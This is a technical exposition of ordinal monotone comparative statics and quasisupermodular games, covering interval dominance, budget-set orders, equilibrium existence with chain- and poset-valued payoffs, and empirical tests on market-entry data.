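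The condition in the first row is LiCalzi and Veinott's superextremality. For example, take the student who gets a C for doing neither activity and a B otherwise. Without lectures, the only best choice is to do the problem sets. With compulsory lectures, the student is indifferent about the problem sets, so the selection is rising only if the student keeps doing them.

The single crossing property has the same three versions. If f is quasisupermodular and has the strict single crossing property, every selection rises or stays the same as t increases. Suppose x is best at t, y is best at a higher t′, and x is not below y. Then x∨y is strictly higher than y. Since x is best at t, quasisupermodularity implies that x∨y is at least as good as y at t. By the strict single crossing property, x∨y is then strictly better than y at t′, which contradicts y being best there.

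With infinitely many actions, the weak version needs another assumption. Kukushkin (2009), in *On the existence of monotone selections*, proves that a rising selection exists if, among other things, every chain of best actions at a given parameter value has a least upper bound within the set of best actions.

### Constraint sets without gaps

Regulations and physical limits often leave a player with an interval of choices, such as all prices below a cap. We could therefore require best choices to rise for every interval, but not for other constraint sets. Quah and Strulovici, in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, find the condition this requires when actions are real numbers.

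Let f and g be a player's payoffs at a lower and a higher parameter value. Then g dominates f in the *interval dominance order* if, for x″ higher than x′,

- f(x″) ≥ f(x′) implies g(x″) ≥ g(x′), and
- f(x″) > f(x′) implies g(x″) > g(x′),

whenever x″ is a best choice under f among all the actions from x′ to x″. The single crossing property requires the same implications for every pair x′ and x″.

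Quah and Strulovici's example is a firm that chooses the capacity of its plant. Suppose each unit sells for 10 and each unit of capacity costs 2. When demand is low, the firm can sell 10 units, which cost 1 each to produce. When demand is high, it can sell 20 units, but they cost 7 each. Some of the firm's profits are:

| Capacity | Profit, low demand | Profit, high demand |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 4 |
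| 10 | 70 | 10 |
| 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 |

In each case profit rises until capacity equals demand and falls after that, so the best capacity rises from 10 to 20. But the single crossing property fails, because the firm prefers 30 to 4 when demand is low and 4 to 30 when it is high. If only these two plants were available, the firm would buy the smaller one when demand was higher. If it can choose any capacity in an interval, it never chooses a smaller one when demand is higher. Interval dominance places no condition on the pair 4 and 30 because 30 isn't the best capacity between them at low demand.

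The proof that interval dominance is sufficient follows the earlier argument. Let x″ be best for f on an interval and x′ be best for g, with x″ higher than x′. Since x″ is best for f on the interval, it is also best from x′ to x″, so the definition applies. Hence g(x″) ≥ g(x′), and x″ is also best for g. If f(x″) were greater than f(x′), then g(x″) would be greater than g(x′), contradicting that x′ is best for g, so x′ is also best for f. Conversely, suppose the implication fails for some x′ and x″. Then best choices fail to rise on the interval from x′ to x″, provided that g has a best choice there.

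The definition uses only comparisons, but for smooth payoffs Quah and Strulovici show it is enough that g′(x) ≥ α(x)·f′(x) for some positive, nondecreasing function α. If α is constant, the single crossing property also holds.

They apply the test to deciding when to end a project that makes money at some times and loses it at others. Let u(s) be the income at time s and δ the discount rate. A project that ends at time x is worth the integral of e^(−δs)·u(s) from 0 to x. Its derivative is e^(−δx)·u(x), so reducing the rate from δ to δ̄ multiplies the derivative by e^((δ−δ̄)x), which rises with x. A more patient owner therefore never ends the project earlier, apart from ties, whatever the pattern of gains and losses.

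The single crossing property can fail here too. Suppose a project earns 3 after one year and loses 4 after two. An owner who discounts by half each year values two years of the project at 3/2 − 4/4 = 1/2, while an owner who doesn't discount values them at −1. If they could only stop at once or continue for two years, the more patient owner would stop and the other would continue. But both would stop after one year if they could.

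### Budgets

A constraint set can grow without rising in the strong set order. Suppose two goods cost 1 each and a consumer's income rises from 1 to 2, which enlarges the budget set. The bundle (1, 0) is affordable at the lower income and (0, 2) at the higher one, but their join, (1, 2), costs 3. So the smaller budget set is not below the larger one in this order, as Barthel and Sabarwal (2017) point out in *Directional Monotone Comparative Statics*.

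A rise in income does not make a consumer's budget set higher in the strong set order, which is the order the theorem uses to compare feasible sets. If it did, the theorem would imply that consumers who strictly prefer more of every good never buy less of anything after becoming richer, because all such consumers have quasisupermodular rankings. But real consumers often replace cheap food with better food when their income rises.

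Barthel and Sabarwal, building on work by John Quah, handle such cases by weakening the order on constraint sets, one good at a time. Suppose a is in the lower set, b is in the higher set, and a contains more of good i than b does. We must then be able to move some fraction v of b − a∧b from b to a so that b − v is in the lower set and a + v is in the higher one. In the example with i = 1, moving (0, 1) changes (1, 0) and (0, 2) into (1, 1) and (0, 1), which cost 2 and 1, so the budget sets are ordered.

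Because more pairs of constraint sets are now ordered, best choices rise only under stronger conditions. One is a version of quasisupermodularity for good i. The other is that a player who finds a at least as good as b still does so after we add any multiple of b − a∧b to both, and likewise with "better" in place of "at least as good". Stating these conditions requires adding bundles of goods but not payoffs. A convenient sufficient condition, which does involve arithmetic on payoffs, is supermodularity together with concavity in every direction that leaves the amount of good i unchanged.

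### Comparing just two problems

Economists often compare just two situations, such as a tax and a subsidy. In their 2025 comment on Milgrom and Shannon's theorem, Amir and Rietzke show that the objective then doesn't have to be quasisupermodular in either situation.

Let f be the lower objective and g the higher one. Amir and Rietzke's exact condition merges the two middle steps of the proof into one:

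- if f(x) ≥ f(x∧y), then g(x∨y) ≥ g(y), and
- if f(x) > f(x∧y), then g(x∨y) > g(y).

This condition is necessary and sufficient for the best choices under g to be above those under f for all ordered constraint sets. The necessity proof uses the same two-element sets as before. If f and g are the same function, the condition is quasisupermodularity.

Finding a quasisupermodular function h that lies between f and g is usually easier. Here, "between" means that h single-crossing dominates f, and g single-crossing dominates h. If x is at least as good as x∧y under f, the same is true under h. By quasisupermodularity, x∨y is then at least as good as y under h, and so also under g. The same argument proves the strict version. For one fixed sublattice, the result also follows from Kukushkin's theorem. The best choices under h are above those under f and below those under g, and the strong set order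 is transitive for non-empty sets.

No such function lies between the student's two rows above. It would have to rank problem sets above nothing, as the low row does, and lectures alone above both activities together, as the high row does, but no quasisupermodular function has both rankings.

In Amir and Rietzke's example, a polluting monopolist chooses output and spending on research and development (R&D). One policy taxes its emissions, which rise with output, and the other subsidises its R&D. Suppose there are two levels of each choice, the tax costs the firm 3 if its output is high, and the subsidy pays 3 if it does R&D:

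| Plan | Payoff under the tax | Payoff with no policy | Payoff under the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low output, no R&D | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| High output, no R&D | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Low output, R&D | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| High output, R&D | 13 | 16 | 19 |

With no policy, the payoffs are quasisupermodular because raising either choice always increases profit. Under the tax they are not, since high output raises the firm's payoff from 10 to 12 without R&D but lowers it from 14 to 13 with R&D. But the no-policy payoffs lie between the other two in the single crossing order. A higher plan never reduces the tax bill, so a change to a higher plan that raises the payoff under the tax also raises it with no policy. A higher plan never reduces the subsidy either, so the change also raises the payoff under the subsidy. The best plan is low output with R&D under the tax, and high output with R&D in the other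 two cases.

The same argument works for any number of levels, as long as profit without either policy is quasisupermodular, the tax never falls with output, and the subsidy never falls with R&D. Amir and Rietzke don't need any assumption about how the policies affect the interaction between output and R&D.

The argument must change if R&D also makes production cleaner. The tax then encourages R&D too, because R&D lowers the firm's tax bill, so the no-policy case may no longer lie in the middle. Amir and Rietzke instead assume that profit is supermodular. This makes the payoff under the subsidy supermodular as well, so that payoff can serve as its own middle function. The best output and R&D are higher under the subsidy than under the tax if extra R&D always increases the subsidy by at least as much as it reduces the tax bill.

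With smooth payoffs, it is enough to find a supermodular function whose partial derivatives all lie between those of the two objectives. Amir and Rietzke use this to compare a monopolist that sells several products with a planner who maximises social welfare. They assume that each product's marginal profit never exceeds its marginal contribution to welfare. If welfare is supermodular in the quantities, the monopolist produces no more of any product than the planner would, apart from ties. The monopolist's profit doesn't have to be quasisupermodular.

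## Equilibria when payoffs lie in any chain

The monotonicity theorem describes how a player's best choices move, but doesn't guarantee that any exist. In a finite game every player has best choices, and Tarski's theorem then gives an equilibrium whether payoffs are numbers or ranked labels such as school grades. In an infinite game a player may have no best response, and may rank outcomes in a way that real numbers can't represent.

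### Rankings without numbers

If a player's outcomes have only countably many levels, real payoffs can represent the ranking. We can list the levels in any order as c₁, c₂, c₃, … and give each level c the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n for which cₙ is below c. If c is below d, the sum for d contains every term in the sum for c plus the term for c itself, so d gets the larger number.

The dictionary order on the unit square can't be represented by real numbers. Suppose a real-valued function u preserved the order. For each x between 0 and 1, the point (x, 0) is below (x, 1), so some rational number lies between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). The intervals for different x don't overlap, so each x would have a different rational number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many x and only countably many rationals. In general, a chain can be represented by real numbers exactly when it has a countable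 subset Z such that, whenever c < d, some z in Z satisfies c ≤ z ≤ d.

We can relabel each column of a payoff table separately, so a game needs payoffs other than real numbers only if real numbers cannot represent the ranking within some column. This can happen even when a player chooses a single number. Suppose a firm wants its price a to be as close as possible to its rival's price t and, of two equally close prices, prefers the higher. Its payoff is the pair (−|a − t|, a) in dictionary order. When t = 1/2, the prices 1/2 − d and 1/2 + d tie on the first coordinate and differ on the second. There are uncountably many such pairs, so by the argument for the unit square, real numbers cannot represent this ranking. The single crossing property still holds, because the firm prefers the higher of two prices exactly when t is at or above their midpoint.

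### When a best response exists

Fix the other players' actions and let f(x) be a player's payoff from action x. For each payoff level c that the player can obtain, the *upper level set* U(c) is the set of actions that give at least c. Shannon's 1990 working paper has a continuity condition that uses only the order: whenever a chain of actions lies in U(c), its least upper bound and greatest lower bound also lie in U(c). On a finite lattice every payoff function meets this condition, since a finite chain contains its bounds. On the interval from 0 to 1, the payoff that equals x for x < 1 and 0 for x = 1 violates it. The actions from 1/2 up to but not including 1 all give at least 1/2, but their least upper bound, 1, gives 0, and the player has no best action.

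If the actions form a complete chain, the condition guarantees a best response. Each U(c) is then a chain, so by the condition it has a greatest element g(c). As c rises, U(c) shrinks, so g(c) never rises. Let m be the greatest lower bound of all the g(c). For any c, the elements g(d) with d ≥ c form a chain inside U(c). Their greatest lower bound is also m, so m is in U(c). This holds for every obtainable c, so m is a best response.

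In a general lattice, U(c) may have several maximal elements and no greatest one, so the proof needs quasisupermodularity. Let c′ be higher than c, with x in U(c) and x′ in U(c′). Then either x∧x′ is in U(c) or x∨x′ is in U(c′), because if x∧x′ is not in U(c), then x is better than x∧x′, and by the strict clause of quasisupermodularity x∨x′ is better than x′. Kukushkin proves that, under the continuity condition, one can then choose an element r(c) from each U(c) so that r(c) rises with c. These elements form a chain whose least upper bound lies in every U(c) and is therefore a best response. Yu uses this argument for payoffs in any chain.

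Without quasisupermodularity, a best response may not exist even when the continuity condition holds. For example, take a lattice with a bottom, a top and infinitely many incomparable elements x₁, x₂, … between them. Let the payoff be n at xₙ and 0 at the bottom and the top. Every chain has at most three elements, so the continuity condition holds, yet no action is best. Kukushkin notes that either clause of quasisupermodularity alone is enough for existence, although the best responses may then not form a sublattice.

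More familiar compactness assumptions imply the order condition. Suppose the actions form a compact space in which the upper level sets and the sets of points above, or below, any given point are closed. Let K be a chain in U(c) with least upper bound s. For each k in K, the points of U(c) between k and s form a closed set that contains k. Any finite number of these sets all contain the largest of their k's, so by compactness all the sets share a point. That point is above every k and at most s, so it is s, and s therefore lies in U(c).

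The order condition isn't necessary for best responses to exist, and dictionary payoffs often violate it. The firm that wants to stay close to its rival's price has a best response, a = t. But when t = 1/2, the prices at least as good as 3/4 are those above 1/4 and up to 3/4, and this set doesn't contain its greatest lower bound. One can often check existence directly. For example, if a payoff compares pairs of continuous functions in dictionary order and the action set is compact, the player can maximise the first function and then the second among the maximisers of the first.

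### From best responses to equilibria

The best responses are the upper level set for the highest payoff, so they contain the bounds of all their chains. They also form a sublattice, by the two clauses of quasisupermodularity. Yu proves a result that Arthur Veinott left unpublished, that a sublattice containing the bounds of all its chains contains the bounds of all its subsets. Such a set is *subcomplete*, which is stronger than being a complete lattice in its own right. For example, the numbers in [0, 1) together with 2 form a complete lattice, in which 2 is the least upper bound of [0, 1). Within the interval [0, 2], however, the least upper bound of [0, 1) is 1, which is missing from the set.

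By the monotonicity theorem, each player's best responses rise in the strong set order as the others' actions rise. The joint best response R assigns a non-empty subcomplete sublattice to each list of actions, and these sets therefore rise with the list. Lin Zhou proved in 1994 that the fixed points of any such R on a complete lattice form a non-empty complete lattice. Tarski's theorem, applied to the greatest and least best responses, already gives a greatest and a least equilibrium. Zhou's theorem also implies that every set of equilibria has a least equilibrium above it and a greatest equilibrium below it.

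To see why, take any set of equilibria and let u be their join in the lattice of all action lists. Consider a list x above u. Each equilibrium e in the set is an element of R(e), and e ≤ x, so the greatest element of R(x) is above e. Since this holds for every e, the greatest element of R(x) is above u, and the part of R(x) above u is not empty. Let g(x) be the least element of this part, which exists because R(x) is subcomplete. If x ≤ y, then g(x)∧g(y) belongs to R(x) and is above u, so

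g(x) ≤ g(x)∧g(y) ≤ g(y).

So g is an increasing function from the lists above u to themselves, and by Tarski's theorem it has a least fixed point z, which is an equilibrium. If y is any other equilibrium above u, then g(y) ≤ y, and Tarski's proof shows that z lies below every y satisfying this inequality. Hence z is the least equilibrium above the whole set. The same argument with the order reversed gives the greatest equilibrium below the whole set.

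Yu's theorem for quasisupermodular games follows. If every player's strategy set is a complete lattice and every payoff function satisfies Shannon's continuity condition in the player's own action, the pure equilibria form a non-empty complete lattice. Each player's payoffs can lie in any chain, there can be infinitely many players, and the theorem uses no topology.

The complete lattice of equilibria need not be a sublattice. Suppose four people work in two pairs, and each chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2. Each wants effort 0 if their partner chooses 0. If their partner works, they want effort 1, or effort 2 when both members of the other pair also work. Let each person's payoff be minus the distance from the effort they want. These payoffs satisfy both ordinal conditions, and the equilibria are (0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, 2). The join of the middle two is (1, 1,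 1, 1), which is not an equilibrium because everyone wants to raise their effort to 2. The least equilibrium above both is (2, 2, 2, 2). *Order-theoretical fixed point theorems for correspondences and application in game theory* (Yu, 2024) gives a similar example with an increasing function on six points, and also weakens the requirement that the values of R be subcomplete.

If payoffs satisfy only half of the continuity condition, a game can have a greatest equilibrium but no least one. In an example of Yu's, the first player chooses a number from 0 to 1 and gets 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The second player always does best by choosing the highest available action. Every positive number is a best response for the first player, so the first player chooses 1 in the greatest equilibrium, and there is no least equilibrium. The set of positive numbers is an upper level set of the first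 player's payoff, and it contains the least upper bounds of its chains but not its greatest lower bound, 0.

The greatest and least equilibria also rise or stay the same when a parameter t rises, provided each payoff has the single crossing property between the player's own action and t, as well as between that action and the others' actions. The greatest equilibrium is the join of all lists x that lie below the greatest element of R(x). When t rises, this greatest element rises or stays the same, so every list that qualified before still qualifies, and the join cannot fall. Other equilibria need not move in this direction.

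Yu's theorem is one of several with the same conclusion. *Existence and structure of Nash equilibria for supermodular games* (2024) recounts that Topkis's 1979 theorem on greatest and least equilibria also covers games where one player's choice restricts another's, while Zhou obtained the complete lattice when players' strategy sets are independent. In 2007, Filippo Calciano extended Zhou's result to quasisupermodular games with real payoffs. The same year, *Ordinal Games* (Durieu, Haller and colleagues, 2007) replaced numerical payoffs with players' rankings of outcomes, which may contain ties and need not have a utility representation. It found that the equilibria of a quasisupermodular game form a non-empty complete lattice under certain compactness and semicontinuity assumptions.

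A ranking with ties is equivalent to a payoff function with values in a chain, since we can take each group of equally good outcomes as one value. Yu therefore studies the same kind of preferences as Durieu and colleagues, but replaces topological assumptions with a condition on chains. Durieu and colleagues also treat games without complementarities. They show that an ordinal game has a *best-response potential*, a single ranking of outcomes that gives every player the same best responses as their own ranking, exactly when best responses never form a cycle.

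Che and colleagues weaken the assumption on strategy sets instead. In the 2026 version of their paper, they require only that each strategy set have a greatest and a least element and that every chain in it have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The six-point set in which (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no join meets these conditions. With a suitably adapted form of quasisupermodularity, the game still has a greatest and a least pure equilibrium.

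### Two errors in an appendix

Theorem A4 in the appendix to Milgrom and Shannon's 1994 paper states that the maximisers of a quasisupermodular function on a complete lattice form a non-empty complete sublattice if the function satisfies a continuity condition along chains. The theorem is correct, but two of the statements leading up to it, A2 and A3, are not.

A2 is about choosing one element from each set in a family so that the choices rise. Kukushkin calls it a misquotation of a result by Veinott and notes that an example Smithson published in 1971 refutes it. Kukushkin also gives a simpler example, which assigns to each non-zero x between −1 and 1 the single number x/2, and to 0 every number in the interval except 0. If we take one element from each of any two of these sets, either their meet is in the set at the smaller x or their join is in the set at the larger x. But a rising choice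 at 0 would have to be at least x/2 for every negative x and at most x/2 for every positive x. It would therefore have to be 0, which is not in the set at 0. The repaired theorem requires each set to contain enough bounds of its own chains, which upper level sets do under the continuity condition.

A3 states that the continuity condition along chains makes a quasisupermodular function upper semicontinuous in the *interval topology*, the coarsest topology in which the points at or above any given point form a closed set, as do those at or below it. Yu's counterexample uses the lattice with a bottom, a top and infinitely many incomparable elements between them. Let f be 0 at one of the middle elements and 1 everywhere else. Then f is supermodular, hence quasisupermodular, and it meets the continuity condition because all chains are finite. The only closed sets in this topology are the finite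 sets and the whole lattice. The set where f equals 1 is infinite and omits one element, so it isn't closed and f isn't upper semicontinuous.

Kukushkin proves A4 for real payoffs without A3, using the repaired version of A2. Yu extends the result to payoffs in any chain and strengthens "complete" to "subcomplete", the condition Zhou's theorem requires. The errors don't affect the monotonicity theorem.

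### A game on the unit square

Suppose two hospitals run a joint service. Each chooses a standard of care (s, c), where s measures survival, c measures comfort, and both lie between 0 and 1. Both hospitals care about survival first and use comfort only to break ties, so they rank standards in dictionary order. Patients pass through both hospitals, and each hospital's payoff is the quality of the service, which is the lower of the two standards.

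The strategy set is the unit square in dictionary order, which is a complete chain. For example, the least upper bound of all the points with s < 1/2 is (1/2, 0), and the greatest lower bound of those with s > 1/2 is (1/2, 1). The edges matter because in the whole plane, the points (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3), … have upper bounds but no least upper bound.

Quasisupermodularity holds automatically because the strategies form a chain. For the single crossing property, let x be one hospital's standard, x′ a higher one, and y the other hospital's standard. Raising x to x′ never lowers the payoff, so the weak clause holds. It strictly raises the payoff exactly when x is below y. In that case x is below every higher y′, so the strict clause holds too. For any level c the hospital can obtain, the upper level set consists of all the standards from c upwards, so it contains the bounds of its chains.

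If the other hospital chooses y, a hospital can get at most y, and it gets y from any standard between y and (1, 1), so these are its best responses. At an equilibrium each hospital's standard must be at least as high as the other's, so the equilibria are all the matching pairs (x, x). They form a complete lattice that is a copy of the unit square. Both hospitals prefer higher equilibria, and no real-valued function represents their ranking of the equilibria.

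The usual existence theorems don't apply directly. When the other hospital chooses (1, 1), a hospital's payoff is its own standard, and no real-valued function can represent the ranking of standards. The ranking is also discontinuous under the ordinary distance in the square, because the standards (1/2 + 1/n, 0) are all above (1/2, 1/2) but converge to (1/2, 0), which is below it.

This game also has increasing differences if we subtract payoff pairs coordinate by coordinate. The gain from raising x to x′ is zero when y is below x, then grows with y until y reaches x′, and stays constant after that. But if we halve both coordinates of each hospital's payoffs whenever the other hospital chooses (1, 1), the gain falls as y rises to (1, 1), and increasing differences fail. The rankings within each column stay the same, so the ordinal conditions still hold and the equilibria don't change.

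### Choosing the order to fit the equilibria

The existence theorem takes an order on each player's actions as given, so one can object that a modeller could choose the order to fit the equilibria. Echenique (2001), in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, proves that if a game has at least two pure equilibria, the set of action lists can be ordered so that it is a complete lattice and the joint best response is increasing.

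The proof orders the lists so that one equilibrium is at the bottom, another is at the top, and all the others are incomparable with each other. The joint best response then rises, but only in the sense that if x ≤ y, some best response to x lies below some best response to y. If x and y are distinct, then x is the bottom or y is the top. In the first case, x is a best response to itself and lies below every best response to y. In the second, y is a best response to itself and lies above every best response to x.

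With this order, the standard prediction that players end up between the least and the greatest equilibrium rules nothing out, because these are the lowest and highest points of the whole set. Echenique shows that in a two-by-two coordination game no order gives a narrower prediction. For finite games with a single equilibrium and unique best responses, a suitable order exists exactly when repeated best responses never return to any strategy profile other than the equilibrium. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so it has no suitable order.

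Echenique's order ranks whole lists of actions, though, while a quasisupermodular game needs a separate order on each player's actions. Suppose two friends each choose a red or a blue shirt and want to match, and a photographer wants to use a flash exactly when the shirts differ. The game has two equilibria, both without the flash, so Echenique's theorem applies. But no orders on the individual players' actions make the photographer's best response increasing in the friends' choices. Whichever colour we call higher for each friend, raising the first friend's choice changes the photographer's best response, and then raising the second's changes it back.

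With only two players and unique best responses, the objection still holds under this requirement. Two equilibria must then differ in both players' actions, so we can put each player's action from one equilibrium at the bottom of that player's order, put the action from the other at the top, and leave the remaining actions incomparable. Best responses rise for the same reason as before. The payoff conditions are harder to satisfy, because quasisupermodularity restricts how players rank the incomparable actions.

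Complementarity has more content when the order is fixed in advance, as with prices or efforts, or when it is used to explain how equilibria change. Echenique gives an example with three points, x, e and e′, and a best-response function for each of two parameter values. The first function maps e to itself and x to e′, and the second maps e′ to itself and x to e. The best response to x therefore moves from e′ to e, so an order in which the parameter change raises best responses must have e′ ≤ e. Such an order cannot also place the new equilibrium e′ above the old equilibrium e.

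### Plans for situations that don't arise

Another objection is that the ordinal conditions are sometimes too strong. *Strategic Complements in Two Stage, 2x2 Games* (Feng and Sabarwal, 2020) studies games in which two players each choose between two actions, see the outcome, and then choose between two actions again. In its example, two firms first choose a cheap or an expensive technology and then a low or a high output. A strategy specifies one technology, plus an output for each of the four possible pairs of technologies, so each firm has 2⁵ = 32 strategies. One strategy is higher than another if it is at least as high in all five choices.

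Suppose the rival chooses the expensive technology, and compare four of the firm's plans:

| Plan | Technology | Output if the firm has cheap and the rival expensive | Output otherwise | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | cheap | high | low | 14 |
| y | expensive | low | low | 4 |
| x∧y | cheap | low | low | 6 |
| x∨y | expensive | high | low | 4 |

The payoffs are those in Feng and Sabarwal's example when the rival always produces little. The plans y and x∨y differ only in what the firm would do in a situation that its own choice of technology rules out, so they give the same payoff. If x is better than x∧y, the strict clause of quasisupermodularity requires x∨y to be better than y. So in any game of this kind with quasisupermodular payoffs, high output can't be better than low output after the firm chooses the cheap technology and its rival the expensive one.

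The single crossing property gives the opposite inequality. If the rival chooses the cheap technology, x and x∧y lead to the same play and so give the same payoff. By the weak clause, x must then be at least as good as x∧y when the rival switches to the expensive technology. So the firm must be indifferent between high and low output after this pair of technologies, whatever the rival produces, and the same argument applies after the reverse pair. Payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution therefore satisfy both conditions with probability zero. With three players, each must be indifferent in six of the eight second-stage games.

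Yet best responses do rise in the example. Feng and Sabarwal show that the two-stage games with rising best responses form a set of infinite measure. They prove that, for a firm whose payoffs all differ, best responses rise if and only if three conditions hold. The firm's choice of technology depends only on the rival's technology, not on the output the rival plans. The firm then chooses low output if the rival's technology is cheap and high output if it is expensive. And the firm never switches to the cheaper technology when the rival switches to the more expensive one.

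Such games can be rare even though the set of them has infinite measure. Suppose a firm's sixteen payoffs are independent draws from the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. If a particular technology followed by low output is always best against a cheap rival, its two possible payoffs must exceed all four payoffs from the other technology, and each must exceed the payoff from high output against the same rival output. If u is the lower of the two payoffs and v the higher, the probability of this is the integral of 2u⁵v over 0 < u < v < 1, which is 1/24. The probability is the same for high output against an expensive rival. Three of the four combinations of technologies are allowed, so the firm's best responses rise with probability 3/24² = 1/192. The probability that both firms' best responses rise is 1 in 36,864.

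Both results depend on ordering complete plans. A plan includes instructions for situations that the rest of the plan prevents. These instructions create ties, and the two conditions restrict what may happen after a tie. Feng and Sabarwal show that if best responses also rise within each second-stage game, the *subgame perfect* equilibria, in which each player's plan remains a best response in every situation that could arise, form a non-empty complete lattice.

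### Testing the hypothesis on entry data

We can test the ordinal conditions when the order is fixed and we observe many groups of players. Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2023), in *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games*, develop a test of whether data on which firms enter which markets are consistent with firms playing a pure equilibrium and each firm's payoffs having the single crossing property. A favourable market characteristic makes entry more attractive, and the rival's entry makes it less attractive. As with two firms that choose quantities, reversing the order on one firm's actions turns this into a game with complementarities.

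For a single group, the hypothesis is equivalent to what Lazzati and colleagues call the *revealed monotonicity axiom*. Under this axiom, a player's action must be at least as high in one observation as in another whenever the others' actions and the characteristics are at least as favourable to a higher action. In a sample of different markets, we don't see how the same pair of firms would act in other circumstances. The test therefore lists every pattern of behaviour that satisfies the axiom and checks whether some mixture of these patterns reproduces the observed frequencies, which is a linear programming problem.

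In their illustration, two characteristics can each raise firm 2's profit. Out of every 12 markets of each kind, the outcomes are:

| Outcome | Neither characteristic | First only | Second only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm enters | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Only firm 1 enters | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Only firm 2 enters | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Both enter | 2 | 4 | 3 |

There are 4³ = 64 possible patterns of behaviour across the three kinds of market. A mixture of seven patterns that satisfy the axiom reproduces the table, so the data are consistent with the ordinal hypothesis. They are inconsistent with a common model in which each characteristic adds a fixed amount to firm 2's profit. The first characteristic raises the number of markets with two entrants by 2 and the second raises it by 1, so the first would have to add more to profit. But the first reduces the number of markets without entrants by 1 and the second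 reduces it by 2, so the second would have to add more. The ordinal model avoids this contradiction because different firms can respond more strongly to different characteristics.

The test doesn't distinguish the ordinal conditions from the cardinal ones. Lazzati and colleagues prove that any behaviour that satisfies the axiom also fits payoffs with increasing differences. One way to see this is to number a player's actions 0, 1, 2, … and, for any circumstances t, let r(t) be the highest action the player took in circumstances no more favourable than t, or 0 if there were none. Then r never falls as t becomes more favourable, and by the axiom it matches every observed choice. The payoff −(a − r(t))² makes r(t) the best action. It has increasing differences because the only term that involves both a and t is 2a·r(t). As in Chambers and Echenique's result on consumers, the choices don't reveal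 the sizes of payoff differences.

The test requires players to have strict preferences, since indifference among all actions would explain any behaviour. It also requires the distribution of payoff functions to be the same in all kinds of market, since otherwise differences between the firms in different markets could explain any frequencies. A rejection could therefore mean that this second assumption is wrong, even if every firm's payoffs have the single crossing property.

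When the data pass, the same linear programme gives bounds on other quantities. One is the largest share of groups in which a given player's behaviour can be explained without assuming that the player responds to the others. If that share is below 1, explaining the data requires some strategic interaction. Another is the largest share of groups for which a given outcome is an equilibrium, including groups that play a different one. If it is close to the share that already plays the outcome, persuading players to coordinate differently can't make the outcome much more common, so a policymaker who wants that has to change payoffs. Lazzati and colleagues compute both kinds of bound in an application to airlines' entry decisions.

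## Payoffs that are only partially ordered

The two hospitals in the game on the unit square put survival first and used comfort only to break ties. A hospital without such a rule can still rank two standards of care if one is better for both survival and comfort, but it may be unable to rank them if one gives better survival and the other more comfort. Its payoffs then form a poset that isn't a chain. Shapley studied games like this in 1959, with payoffs that are lists of numbers with no fixed exchange rate between them.

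Incomparable payoffs also arise when a player settles for what is good enough. Suppose a manager ignores differences in profit of up to 2 million, so one action is better than another only if it earns over 2 million more. A profit of 10 million is then better than 7 million, but 9 million is neither better nor worse than either. These payoffs can't lie in a chain, because 9 would have to tie with both 10 and 7, and so 10 would tie with 7. They do lie in a poset if we represent each profit u by the interval from u to u + 2 and rank one interval above another only when the two don't overlap and the first is higher. Kukushkin (2010), in *Strategic complementarity and substitutability without transitive indifference*, gives a reason to study such players. If a payoff is bounded but has no maximum, the player has no best response, yet for any positive tolerance some action is good enough.

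### Greatest values

A payoff is a *greatest* value if it is at least as high as all the others, and it is *undominated* if none of the others is higher. These mean the same thing in a chain but can differ in a poset. For example, if the only payoffs available are (1, 0) and (0, 1), ordered componentwise, both are undominated and neither is greatest. We therefore have to choose whether a best response must give a greatest payoff or only an undominated one. We also have to choose whether "at least as good" in the weak clauses of quasisupermodularity and the single crossing property keeps its literal meaning or becomes "not worse", which includes incomparable payoffs.

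With greatest values and the literal reading, the proof that best choices rise works as it does for chains. Every comparison in it either involves a greatest value, which is comparable with all the others, or follows from one of the clauses. If x is a best choice and x∧y is not, the proof concludes that x is better than x∧y. This is the only step that seems to need a chain, but it holds without one because the payoff of x is at least as high as that of x∧y, and if the two were equal, x∧y would be a best choice too.

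The converse becomes weaker. If a constraint set contains just two actions and their payoffs are incomparable, it has no best action, so the requirement that best actions rise holds trivially. The argument with two-element constraint sets therefore shows only that if x is at least as good as x∧y, then x∨y is either at least as good as y or incomparable to it.

This approach requires us to assume that greatest responses exist, even in a finite game. A player whose two actions always pay (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfies both conditions, because their premises never hold, but has no greatest response to anything the others do. If payoffs list several criteria and we compare them criterion by criterion, a greatest choice must maximise every criterion at once. When each criterion satisfies the ordinal conditions, its set of maximisers rises with t, and so does the intersection of these sets, but the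 intersection may be empty. If every player always has a greatest response, Tarski's theorem gives a finite game a greatest and a least equilibrium, as before.

For infinite games, Yu cites Carl and Heikkilä (2010), who show that a quasisupermodular game has a least and a greatest pure equilibrium even if payoffs lie in a poset and satisfy only a weaker continuity condition than Milgrom and Shannon's.

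### Undominated values and the two-sided condition

Most players with conflicting criteria have no greatest response, so it is more natural to let them choose any undominated action. An equilibrium is then a list of actions from which no player can move to something better. But best responses may now fall even when payoffs satisfy the single crossing property, if we read its weak clause literally. Suppose a player chooses 0 or 1 and gets these payoffs:

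| Own action | Rival chooses 0 | Rival chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

When the rival chooses 0, the two payoffs are incomparable, so neither clause of the single crossing property applies. As the rival's choice increases, the set of undominated responses shrinks from {0, 1} to {0}, so its greatest element falls from 1 to 0.

Kukushkin's definition of single crossing prevents this. It applies to any strict preference, meaning a relation "better than" for each value of the parameter, and it has two halves:

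- if a higher action is better than a lower one at t, it is also better at every higher t′, and
- if a lower action is better than a higher one at t′, it is also better at every lower t.

The first half is the strict clause. With "not worse" in place of "at least as good", the weak clause becomes "if the higher action is not worse at t, it is not worse at t′", and the second half is the contrapositive of this. When payoffs lie in a chain, "not worse" means "at least as good", so the definition is equivalent to Milgrom and Shannon's. In the table, action 0 is better than action 1 when the rival chooses 1, so the second half requires action 0 to be better when the rival chooses 0 too. The condition fails because the two actions are incomparable in that case.

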